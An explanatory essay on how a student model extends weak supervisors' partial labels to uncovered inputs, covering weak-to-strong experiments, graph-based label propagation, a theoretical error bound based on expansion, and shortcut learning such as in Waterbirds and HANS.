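# Coverage expansion along the wrong similarity structure

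## Supervisors, students and inputs without labels

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs tagged with the names of the animals in them or film reviews marked positive or negative. Correct labels cost money, and for some tasks nobody can supply them reliably, so practitioners often settle for a cheaper source, such as a keyword rule, a smaller model, or a person who can judge only some cases. This is called weak supervision. The source of the labels is the *weak supervisor* (many papers call it the teacher), and the more capable model that learns from them is the *student*. The weak supervisor's labels are called *pseudolabels* because they may be wrong.

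A weak supervisor often labels only part of the data. A keyword rule can't label a text that contains none of its keywords, and when a language model assigns the labels, engineers often keep only those that look reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a recent method of this kind, in which a neural network predicts which pseudolabels are correct and the student trains only on those. Inputs with a pseudolabel are called *covered*, and the rest *uncovered*.

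The student still produces an answer for every input. On uncovered inputs, it extends what it learned from the covered ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) calls this *coverage expansion*, but only when the student does well. The same process can also spread wrong labels, so the term is more useful if it applies whether the student's answers are right or wrong.

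Whether coverage expansion works depends on the student's *similarity structure*, meaning which inputs it treats as alike and so tends to give the same label. If that structure follows the true classes, the student can label many inputs correctly from a few labels. But if it treats an uncovered input as similar to covered inputs of another class, it will probably give that input the wrong label, even when every pseudolabel was correct. The problem also matters when people train AI systems on work they can only partly check, because those people are weak supervisors and the work they cannot check is uncovered.

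### A rule with two keywords

Lang and colleagues classify film reviews from IMDb, an online film database, as positive or negative. Their weak supervisor is a very crude rule. It gives a review a positive pseudolabel if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", a negative one if "horrible" occurs more often, and none otherwise. The rule covers 6% of the 25,000 training reviews, so the student has roughly 1,500 pseudolabels and no label of any kind for the other 23,500 reviews.

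One of the paper's examples is a negative review containing the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden." The rule labels the review positive. Deleting "incredible" would leave the review uncovered, and replacing it with "horrible" would make the rule label it correctly, though neither change alters the reviewer's opinion of the film.

A student can improve on such a supervisor in two ways. *Pseudolabel correction* happens on covered inputs, when the student's answer is right and the pseudolabel was wrong. Coverage expansion happens on uncovered inputs, which have no pseudolabels. Let *y*(*x*) be the true label of an input *x* and *ỹ*(*x*) its pseudolabel, and let *S* be the covered set and *T* the uncovered set. The training objective does not include *T*. It favors a classifier *f* that rarely disagrees with *ỹ* on *S*, but the user wants an *f* that rarely disagrees with *y* on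 *S* and *T* together.

Lang and colleagues trained two students on these pseudolabels. Both are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. They differ only in their features. The first student uses a bag of words, which counts each word and ignores word order. The second uses embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers and tends to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The table gives their percentage accuracy on test reviews. The SentenceBERT figures for training on pseudolabels are means over five runs.

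| Test reviews | Keyword rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, truly negative | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, truly positive | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, truly negative | no label | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, truly positive | no label | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

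The bag-of-words student matched the rule's accuracy on covered reviews and called every uncovered review negative. This can happen because a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word fit the pseudolabels perfectly, leaving nothing for training to improve. A review with neither word is then scored by the model's constant term alone, so all such reviews get the same label. That label was probably negative because around 70% of the rule's pseudolabels are negative, by the paper's rounded shares.

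The SentenceBERT student did far better on uncovered reviews, the kind for which it had never seen a label. On average, it misclassified about 14% of the uncovered negative reviews and 25% of the uncovered positive ones. The paper's main text gives 16% and 29%, the worst results for each class across the five runs.

Correction was less consistent. On covered negative reviews, the student cut the rule's error by more than half. On covered positive reviews, the gain of two points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (4.6 points), and the worst run did slightly worse than the rule. So on positive reviews, the labels spread reasonably well to new cases but the wrong ones mostly stayed wrong, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

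The last row of the table suggests that the simplicity of word counts does not explain the whole difference between the two students. They finish 4.5 points apart with true labels and nearly 32 points apart with the keyword pseudolabels. The comparison is imperfect because full supervision also means many more labelled reviews, but it does show that word counts contain enough information to judge most reviews. A student could fit the keyword labels without using that information.

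Lang and colleagues point out that regularization, a penalty on large weights, could also change what the bag-of-words student learns, presumably by moving some weight onto words that tend to occur alongside the two keywords. This example covers only one rule on one data set, and they call their experiments limited in scope.

### Where the similarity comes from

Both students learned from the same rule but used different representations. This difference should matter so much because the pseudolabels don't determine how a classifier labels the uncovered reviews. If a classifier fits the pseudolabels on the covered reviews, reversing all its answers on the uncovered ones leaves the fit unchanged, because no uncovered review enters the training objective. The same is true of every other way of labelling the uncovered set. Since the pseudolabels don't specify which inputs are alike, which of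 these classifiers results depends on the student's features, its pretraining and the procedure that fits it.

In the bag-of-words representation, the versions of the "burden" sentence with and without "horrible" differ in exactly the word that the classification depends on. SentenceBERT presumably places the two versions close together, so a boundary that puts one on the negative side will usually put the other there too. Lang and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound on the error for uncovered inputs, which depends on how well such neighbourhoods connect uncovered inputs to covered ones.

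Pretraining provides further evidence that the representation matters. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used as students hundreds of checkpoints, copies saved at successive points during pretraining, from two open families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only the later checkpoints beat their weak supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp. Success also correlated with how far the model represented concepts as straight-line directions in its internal activations.

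The paper adds a mathematical model with a target chosen to be hard to learn. There, a student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing, even from true labels, and performs worse than the weak supervisor. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the target that training on weak labels moves it closer.

The correlation across checkpoints doesn't prove that the representation alone produces the effect, because many other things also improve during pretraining. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that students without pretraining can outperform their supervisors in certain settings. Still, the result fits the film reviews well.

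A rich representation creates its own difficulty because it offers many ways for two inputs to be alike. Two film reviews can share a genre, a writing style or an opinion, but only the opinion matters to the task. Researchers therefore commonly distinguish between *core features*, which are properties of the input that determine the true label wherever the task is posed, and *spurious features*, which correlate with the label on the covered inputs but not on all others.

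Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, illustrate spurious correlations with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures used to train models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 240 of the 4,795 pictures, or 5%, break this pattern. Suppose a weak supervisor labelled only pictures that follow the pattern, and got every label right. A student that sorts by background would fit those labels as well as one that sorts by bird, but the two would disagree on every landbird over water.

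### The weak-to-strong experiment

Much of the current interest in students that outperform their supervisors goes back to an OpenAI experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers were worried that people will have to train future AI systems whose work they cannot evaluate, such as a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. They had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

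They finetuned a small pretrained model on true labels (finetuning is further training on a particular task) and used it to label a fresh set of examples. Then they finetuned a large pretrained model on those pseudolabels. Finally, for comparison, they finetuned the large model on true labels, and took its score as the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of the best the student could do. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

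$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance} - \text{weak performance}}$$

The numerator of the PGR is the *weak-to-strong gain*, the student's accuracy minus the weak supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on pseudolabels worked as well as training on true labels.

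The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, though by very different margins:

- **Language tasks.** On 22 classification benchmarks, which ranged from ethics to sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the pseudolabel. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.
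- **Chess puzzles.** Here the student had to find the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks.
- **Reward modelling.** A reward model predicts which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use it to train assistants. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

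The weak result on reward modelling is worrying because that task is the closest of the three to how developers align their models. Burns and colleagues also warned that their figures may be too optimistic, because future models may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated the errors of small models, and because the pretraining data probably contained human-level examples of many of the tasks.

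The experiment is only indirect evidence about coverage expansion. The small model labelled every example in the student's training set, so the main results mostly concern pseudolabel correction. PGR is also an average, so it can be high even when the student gets a large block of examples wrong. The film reviews give an example, by rough arithmetic. If a coin toss decides the reviews that the keyword rule leaves unlabelled, the rule's overall accuracy is about 52%. The bag-of-words student then has a PGR of about zero. The SentenceBERT student has a PGR of about 0.8, even though it misjudges a quarter of the uncovered positive reviews.

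Later work has extended the experiment with uneven success. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports the effect in interactive tasks, where a model must carry out a sequence of actions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that on a chat preference task, the best of four earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning by hand, while a method that AI research agents found reached 0.97. That method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

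## How labels spread across true class boundaries

In the film-review and weak-to-strong experiments, the students' similarity structure is inside a representation, where it is hard to inspect. An older method from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, represents the structure explicitly as a graph. Following a label from one input to the next on this graph shows where it crosses into the wrong class.

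### Labels on a graph

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, treat every input as a node and join pairs of nodes by weighted links. The more similar two inputs are, the larger the weight. Labelled nodes keep their labels, and each unlabelled node *i* receives a score *f*(*i*). The method chooses the scores that minimize

$$E(f) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\bigl(f(i)-f(j)\bigr)^2$$

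where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*. The sum is large when strongly linked nodes have different scores. At the minimum, every unlabelled node's score is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. If the labels are −1 and +1 (the paper uses 0 and 1), the sign of the score gives the predicted class.

Suppose a node *u* whose true class is −1 has a link of weight 3 to an example labelled +1 and a link of weight 1 to an example labelled −1. Its score is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 4 = +0.5, so the method puts it in the wrong class. Now add a node *v*, also truly −1, whose only link is to *u*. Its score is the average over that one neighbour, so it is also +0.5. Both labels are correct, and the errors come entirely from the links.

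Zhu and colleagues also describe the scores in terms of a random walk. A particle starts at an unlabelled node and moves along links, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it reaches a labelled node. A particle that starts at *u* ends at the +1 example three times out of four. One that starts at *v* has to pass through *u*, so its odds are the same.

The same wrong score has different causes in *u* and *v*. Before any change, *v* has no direct link to a labelled example of its own class, while *u* has one but has a stronger link to the other class. If *v* gains a link of weight 1 to an example labelled −1, and the link between *u* and *v* also has weight 1, the averages settle at −1/3 for *v* and +1/3 for *u*. The new link therefore corrects *v* but not *u*.

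Zhu and colleagues write that using the scores directly on real data tends to produce severely unbalanced classifications, because the link weights are often poorly estimated and do not reflect the goal of the classification. Their main remedy rescales the scores so that the predicted classes have the right proportions. This moves the cut-off between the classes but leaves the nodes in the same order, so it can change how many nodes receive each label without correcting the position of a node ranked among those of the other class.

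Zhu and colleagues also adjust the weights themselves, by searching for the feature scales that make the predictions on unlabelled nodes most confident. This is risky here, since strengthening the link between *u* and the +1 example would make the wrong answer more confident. They argue that the fixed labels rule out most of the arbitrary labellings that would also be confident. But they note that as the scales shrink towards zero, the method repeatedly finds the unlabelled input closest to any labelled one, copies the label, and treats the copy as a label. They expect this to work well only when the classes are extremely well separated. Otherwise a single wrong copy can pass its label on to the inputs labelled after it.

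### A bound on the error for uncovered inputs

A neural network student doesn't average over an explicit graph, so a guarantee for it needs weaker assumptions about how labels spread. Lang and colleagues prove such a guarantee from three definitions.

- **Neighbourhood.** Each input *x* has a set of neighbours, and if *x* is a neighbour of *x′* then *x′* is a neighbour of *x*. The neighbours could be the fluent paraphrases of a text, or all inputs within a fixed distance in some representation. The theorem holds for any choice.
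- **Robustness.** A student is robust at *x* if it gives all the neighbours of *x* the same label as *x*.
- **Expansion.** Take one true class *i*, with covered inputs *S*ᵢ and uncovered inputs *T*ᵢ. Let *A* be a part of *S*ᵢ, such as the inputs whose pseudolabels are correct. A family of subsets of *T*ᵢ satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion towards *A* if every subset in the family that makes up more than a share *q* of *T*ᵢ has neighbours that make up more than *c* times that share of *A*.

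With *c* = 0.8, for example, a set containing a tenth of the uncovered inputs must have neighbours that make up more than 8% of *A*. The theorem needs expansion only for the sets of robust mistakes, and of robust correct answers, that the given type of student could produce.

The proof works by making errors on uncovered inputs visible in training. If a robust student mislabels an uncovered input, it gives that input's neighbours the same wrong label and so disagrees with any correct pseudolabels they have. It must also disagree with wrong pseudolabels on the neighbours of any uncovered input it labels correctly.

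Let *α* be the share of wrong pseudolabels in *S*ᵢ, *ε* the share of *S*ᵢ on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabels (its *weak error*), and *e* its true error on *T*ᵢ. If the student is robust everywhere and both kinds of set expand, then

$$\varepsilon \ge c(1-\alpha)\,e + c\,\alpha\,(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \le \frac{\varepsilon - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}$$

The full theorem allows for sets too small to expand, and for a share *ρ* of *T*ᵢ at which the student is not robust:

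$$e \le \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho + \max\left(q,\ \frac{\varepsilon - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right)$$

It applies only if *ε* + *ρ* < *c*(1 − *q* − *α*). This condition rules out the student that gets nearly everything in *T*ᵢ wrong.

Suppose a tenth of the pseudolabels are wrong (*α* = 0.1), the weak error is 0.12 and *q* is 0.05. The table shows what happens when robustness or expansion gets worse.

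| Case | *c* | *ρ* | *ε* + *ρ* | *c*(1 − *q* − *α*) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully robust student, good expansion | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 6.25% |
| Student not robust on 30% of uncovered inputs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 40% |
| Fully robust student, poor expansion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.085 | none |

The 6.25% bound requires expansion towards both correct and wrong pseudolabels. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that requires expansion only towards the correct ones. For the case in the top row, this version gives a looser bound of about 17%.

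### Links to the wrong class and missing links

The two worse cases in the table correspond to the problems with *u* and *v*. A neighbourhood may contain inputs of another class, but expansion counts only links within a class, so links to the wrong class affect the bound through robustness. If an uncovered negative review has a positive review as a neighbour, a student that labels both correctly isn't robust there, and a student that gives both the same label gets one wrong. When correct labelling forces disagreement with neighbours on 30% of the uncovered inputs, the bound on a perfect student's error is 40%, although its real error is zero. Agreement between neighbours is no longer enough to guarantee zero error.

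In this strict version, a student is non-robust at an input if it labels even one neighbour differently from that input. Lang and colleagues relax this by letting the student label up to a share *η* of the neighbours differently. For instance, if a student labels 2% of neighbours differently on average, it can do so for more than 10% of them on at most 20% of inputs. The relaxed version also requires expansion to hold after a share *η* of the link weight is removed. The guarantee can therefore hold despite some stray links between classes, but not if a neighbourhood mixes them systematically.

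Missing links lower *c* instead. A large block of uncovered inputs may have very few neighbours with pseudolabels, so a student can mislabel the whole block while fitting the pseudolabels almost perfectly. The bag-of-words student did this when it labelled every uncovered film review negative. The theorem gives no guarantee in such cases, but a student might still label the block correctly by luck or for reasons the theorem leaves out.

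The repairs also differ. New pseudolabels in the neglected region can supply missing links, as the extra link did for *v*. Where inputs resemble the wrong class, new labels help only if enough of them are nearby to outweigh the bad links. Otherwise, the student needs a different measure of similarity.

Both faults can occur together. Suppose the weak supervisor for Waterbirds labels only pictures in which bird and background match, and two pictures count as neighbours if they share a background. An uncovered landbird over water then has covered waterbirds as neighbours but no covered landbirds. A student that classifies by background is perfectly robust on these neighbourhoods and fits every pseudolabel, but gets every uncovered picture wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because *c* is zero and the theorem's condition fails.

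Neighbourhoods based on the bird would give a much better guarantee, but only for a student that is robust on them. The theorem works with any choice of neighbourhood, so anyone using it has to find one that follows the true classes and then check that the student is robust on it.

### Measuring expansion

Lang and colleagues tried to measure expansion on the IMDb film reviews, using SentenceBERT students and treating paraphrases as neighbours. For a set of student mistakes, expansion is the share of covered reviews that have a neighbour in the set, divided by the share of uncovered reviews that are in the set. The denominator is easy to estimate with true labels, but the numerator is much harder because a finite sample may contain no two reviews that paraphrase each other.

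The researchers generate the neighbours with a paraphrase model. It rewrites each covered review while a filter blocks the words "horrible" and "incredible", so the new version is uncovered. The researchers then count how often these paraphrases fall in the student's set of mistakes. If the student misjudged 20% of ordinary uncovered reviews and 15% of the paraphrases, for example, the estimated expansion for that set would be 15/20, or 0.75. The same calculation for the student's correct answers gives expansion towards the wrongly labelled reviews.

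The value of *c* should come from the worst set that any student of this kind could produce, but finding that set is intractable. Lang and colleagues instead trained five students on different random samples of the pseudolabelled reviews and took the lowest ratio. This can overestimate *c*, because a worse set may exist. They also generated only one neighbour per review, which can underestimate *c*, because a review whose single paraphrase falls outside the set may have another paraphrase inside it.

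| Film reviews by true class | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong pseudolabels, *α* | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion towards correct pseudolabels | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion towards wrong pseudolabels | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Weak error, worst of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Reported bound on uncovered error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Actual uncovered error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The bounds use a version of the theorem with separate values of *c* for correct and wrong pseudolabels. Both bounds are better than guessing, and the positive-review bound is close to the actual error. The figure of 0.16 for negative reviews means that, in the worst run, the student misjudged paraphrases of correctly labelled negative reviews only about a sixth as often as ordinary uncovered ones. Many of its mistakes were probably in places where the covered reviews had few neighbours.

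These bounds are not full guarantees, because Lang and colleagues left out the robustness term when they calculated them. The omission matters for the negative reviews. Using the rounded figures, the right-hand side of the theorem's condition is at most 0.16 × 0.89, or about 0.14, and the weak error accounts for 0.12 of that. The theorem therefore applies only if the student is non-robust on no more than about 2% of uncovered negative reviews. For positive reviews, the limit is about 21%.

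The method also needs true labels, which a user of weak supervision usually lacks, to divide the covered reviews into those with correct and wrong pseudolabels and to identify the student's mistakes on uncovered ones. Lang and colleagues also used a classifier trained on true labels to remove any paraphrase that seemed to have changed class. The definition of expansion requires this filter, but the filter also removes links to the wrong class before anyone can count them. So the procedure can detect missing links, but the links that cause problems for *u* would show up only in the robustness term.

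Even with true labels, the result depends on the assumption that paraphrases are the right neighbours. This is reasonable for opinions about films, since a good paraphrase keeps the opinion. It is less clear what would replace paraphrases for a long piece of code or a scientific argument, where a small edit can change whether the work is correct. Lang and colleagues present the procedure as evidence for their assumptions, not as a training tool.

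### How a representation creates bad links

If neighbours are inputs that lie close together in a representation, then how that representation was trained determines which inputs are linked. A common method is *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place some pairs of inputs close together and others far apart. The close pairs are altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops, in the unsupervised form, and images with the same class label in the supervised form. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies a failure of each form.

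*Class collapse* affects the supervised form. The network merges the subclasses within a training class, so a later classifier can't tell them apart. In the paper's example, a representation trained to separate dogs from cats may put fluffy and non-fluffy dogs in the same place. This does no harm if the next task is also to separate dogs from cats. But if a weak supervisor labels a few animals as fluffy, the student will extend the label to both fluffy and non-fluffy dogs.

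Xue and colleagues observed the process on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories sorted into 20 broader groups. They trained a network on the 20 group labels and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 categories from its representation. Accuracy on the categories rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell, while accuracy on the groups didn't drop. Accuracy on some categories reached about 80% before declining.

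Category accuracy is 26% in the paper's results for this type of training. A model that always picked the right group and guessed among its five categories would score 20%, so little of the distinction between categories within a group remained. Adding the unsupervised objective to the supervised one raised accuracy to 41%.

The training objective alone doesn't force subclasses to collapse together on new images. Xue and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, some solutions that fit the training data as well as possible still separate the subclasses on test data, though the one with the smallest weights does not. They conjecture that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, causes the collapse because it tends to find simple solutions.

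*Feature suppression* affects the unsupervised form. To recognise two altered copies of one image, the network needs features that distinguish that image from others, and these may have nothing to do with the class. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, the smallest-weight solution in the paper's linear model keeps those along which the images vary most, and drops the class feature if it isn't among them.

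To test this, Xue and colleagues added an extra channel of random bits to images. On the version of CIFAR-100 with one random bit, accuracy on the 20 groups was 24% with a very narrow network and 57% with one 32 times as wide. Part of that gain may come from the wider network's greater capacity, because width changes more than the size of the representation. An experiment with handwritten digits varied the size of the representation itself. A larger representation again weakened the suppression, and more random bits made it worse.

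A bigger representation doesn't help if nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature, such as a distinctive coloured background, and the altered copies preserve that feature better than the class feature. The linear model then drops the class feature however large the representation is. To prevent this, the copies have to change the irrelevant feature, for example by altering the colours, but teaching a network to ignore a change can also remove information that the task needs.

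Class collapse and feature suppression seem likely to damage the links in different ways. Class collapse brings members of different subclasses together but doesn't push members of the same subclass apart, so it mostly adds wrong links. Feature suppression can both add wrong links and remove correct ones. For example, two pictures of the digit 7 with different random bits may end up far apart, while a 7 and a 2 with the same bits may end up close together. Xue and colleagues didn't use a weak supervisor in their experiments, so applying their results to coverage expansion is an inference from what the representations lose.

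### When a student learns from its own answers

So far the labels have spread once, from the weak supervisor to the student. Many semi-supervised methods repeat this step with the student as its own weak supervisor. The student labels the uncovered inputs, trains on those labels, and then labels the inputs again.

The small graph shows how repetition can erase a correct prediction. With the extra link in place, *u* scored +1/3 and *v* scored −1/3, so *v* was classified correctly. If a training procedure then rounds the score of *u* to a pseudolabel of +1 and treats it as fixed, the average at *v* becomes (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, which favors neither class. Rounding discards the information that the evidence about *u* was mixed.

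*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in image classifiers. It defines *confirmation bias* as overfitting to incorrect pseudolabels that the network itself predicted. Training on a wrong answer makes the network more confident in it, which tends to make the error harder to correct. The paper's starting method used the network's class probabilities as pseudolabels, without rounding them to a single class, and updated them after every epoch, but the network still fitted its errors.

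With 4,000 true labels, this simple method misclassified 11.4% of validation images on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 48.5% on CIFAR-100. Arazo and colleagues then added *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two images and the same blends of their labels. This makes predictions less confident, and it reduced the errors to 7.2% and 41.8%. Mixup also helps in ordinary training, so reduced confirmation bias may not account for the whole improvement.

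Mixup was not enough when true labels were scarce. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was still 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images then contains about one true label, so the pseudolabels dominate the objective. Arazo and colleagues therefore guaranteed a minimum number of truly labelled images in each batch. In their toy example of two interlocking crescents with four labels each, simple pseudolabelling produced a straight boundary that did not follow the shape of the data. Mixup bent the boundary towards the crescents, and the minimum number of true labels improved it further.

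The timing of the errors appears to matter too. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudolabels at the end of training and finds that it grows more severe with fewer labels. The method clusters the data to get better pseudolabels at the start, which improved the final result. The paper suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong pseudolabels may happen early in training. If so, a late correction has to undo what the student has already learned. Like the graph, however, clustering helps only if the clusters follow the true classes.

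Repeated pseudolabelling can also help some groups at the expense of others. *The Rich Get Richer (2021)* reports, from both theory and experiments, that a broad family of semi-supervised methods helps the better-off subpopulations and harms the worse-off ones. This is plausibly because groups that the student initially classifies well get mostly correct pseudolabels and improve, while the student trains on its own errors for groups it initially classifies poorly. Overall accuracy can still rise if the groups that gain are large enough.

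## How a spurious feature decides uncovered inputs

Wrong links between inputs often come from a single spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. Which inputs the weak supervisor labels can make such a feature look far more reliable than it is.

### Two rules for the same labels

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when location no longer predicted the class.

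The labels could not have ruled out the location rule, because it agrees with the shape rule on every training picture. This is called *underdetermination*, where several rules fit the labels equally well and differ only on unlabelled inputs.

Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues stress that networks like this generalise, but in a direction nobody intended.

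Ordinary training doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut, and a random sample of the labelled data can't expose it, because the same correlation holds there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can rely on spurious features alone, score well on data like its training data, and do arbitrarily badly elsewhere.

Suppose a weak supervisor covers 40% of 10,000 inputs in a two-class task and labels every covered input correctly. A spurious cue matches the true label on 95% of the covered inputs but only 50% of the uncovered ones.

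| Inputs | Cue matches label | Cue contradicts label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Uncovered | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| All | 6,800 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

A student that follows the cue scores 95% on covered inputs and 68% overall. A developer who tests it on held-out covered inputs will measure about 95% and have no reason to suspect that its overall score is much lower.

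A perfect rule would fit all 4,000 labels here, while the cue fits all but 200. Those 200 exceptions are the only evidence against the cue. If the weak supervisor also relies on the cue and mislabels them, the cue fits every pseudolabel and the perfect rule misses 5%. Noise in the core feature can also make the cue the better fit. If the best rule that uses the core feature is right on 90% of inputs everywhere, it fits the covered labels less well than the cue, even though it is 22 points more accurate overall.

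### How coverage creates the correlation

The choice of which inputs to label can strengthen a correlation even if every label is correct. In this example, the cue matches the label on 68% of all 10,000 inputs but on 95% of the covered ones, because the weak supervisor labelled 56% of the inputs on which cue and label agree and only 6% of those on which they conflict.

This is easy to do by accident because supervisors label what they recognise. Someone who sorts bird photographs and skips the doubtful ones will probably skip landbirds over water more often, since the background suggests the wrong answer. The keyword rule for film reviews is an extreme case, since it covers only reviews that contain one of its two cues.

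Confidence thresholds, which keep only a classifier's most confident labels, can have the same effect. They are common in self-training, where a student learns from its own labels. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) explains that a high threshold reduces the risk of wrong pseudolabels, but a very high one relies too heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased by a small labelled sample.

A threshold can bias a training set even when it lets through no errors. For example, a classifier might add two scores for a bird picture. The bird's shape contributes +2 for a waterbird and −2 for a landbird, and the background contributes +1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. The total is ±3.5 when shape and background agree and ±0.5 when they conflict. Its sign is always right because shape has the larger weight. But if an engineer keeps only pictures whose total is above 1 or below −1, this removes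 every conflicting picture, so bird and background always match in the resulting training set.

Self-training can also weaken a shortcut. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) starts with a classifier that uses a spurious correlation and continues training it on its own labels for data in which the correlation no longer holds. This reduced its reliance on the spurious feature if the classifier was accurate enough at the start. In one test with coloured digits, where colour matched the class with probability 0.97 in the original training data, the classifier began at only 72% accuracy on the new data and self-training made it worse. The unlabelled data therefore need to contain inputs on which the spurious feature and the label conflict, and a threshold that removes those inputs could undo the benefit.

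### Overlapping words

The clearest historical example in language comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They suspected that models were using three unreliable rules:

- **Lexical overlap.** A sentence implies any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
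- **Subsequence.** A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** A sentence implies any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

MNLI, the usual training set, rewards a model for adopting these rules. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the first sentence has a negation and the second does not, so a model can handle those with a separate negation rule and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

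McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They trained four models on MNLI. Three learned from MNLI alone, while the fourth, BERT, had already been pretrained on a large body of text. The table shows each model's accuracy as a percentage. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

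| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, rule gives right answer | Overlap rule fails | Subsequence rule fails | Constituent rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses parse trees) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain these results. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy whether or not the first sentence implied the second, and linguists averaged 97%. BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier research had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subject from object, yet it scored 0% when the only change was to swap the two.

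Sentences like those in HANS that contradict the rules are so rare in MNLI that they are nearly uncovered, and the models extended the overlap rule to them. MNLI is not a case of weak supervision, however, since people labelled all of it.

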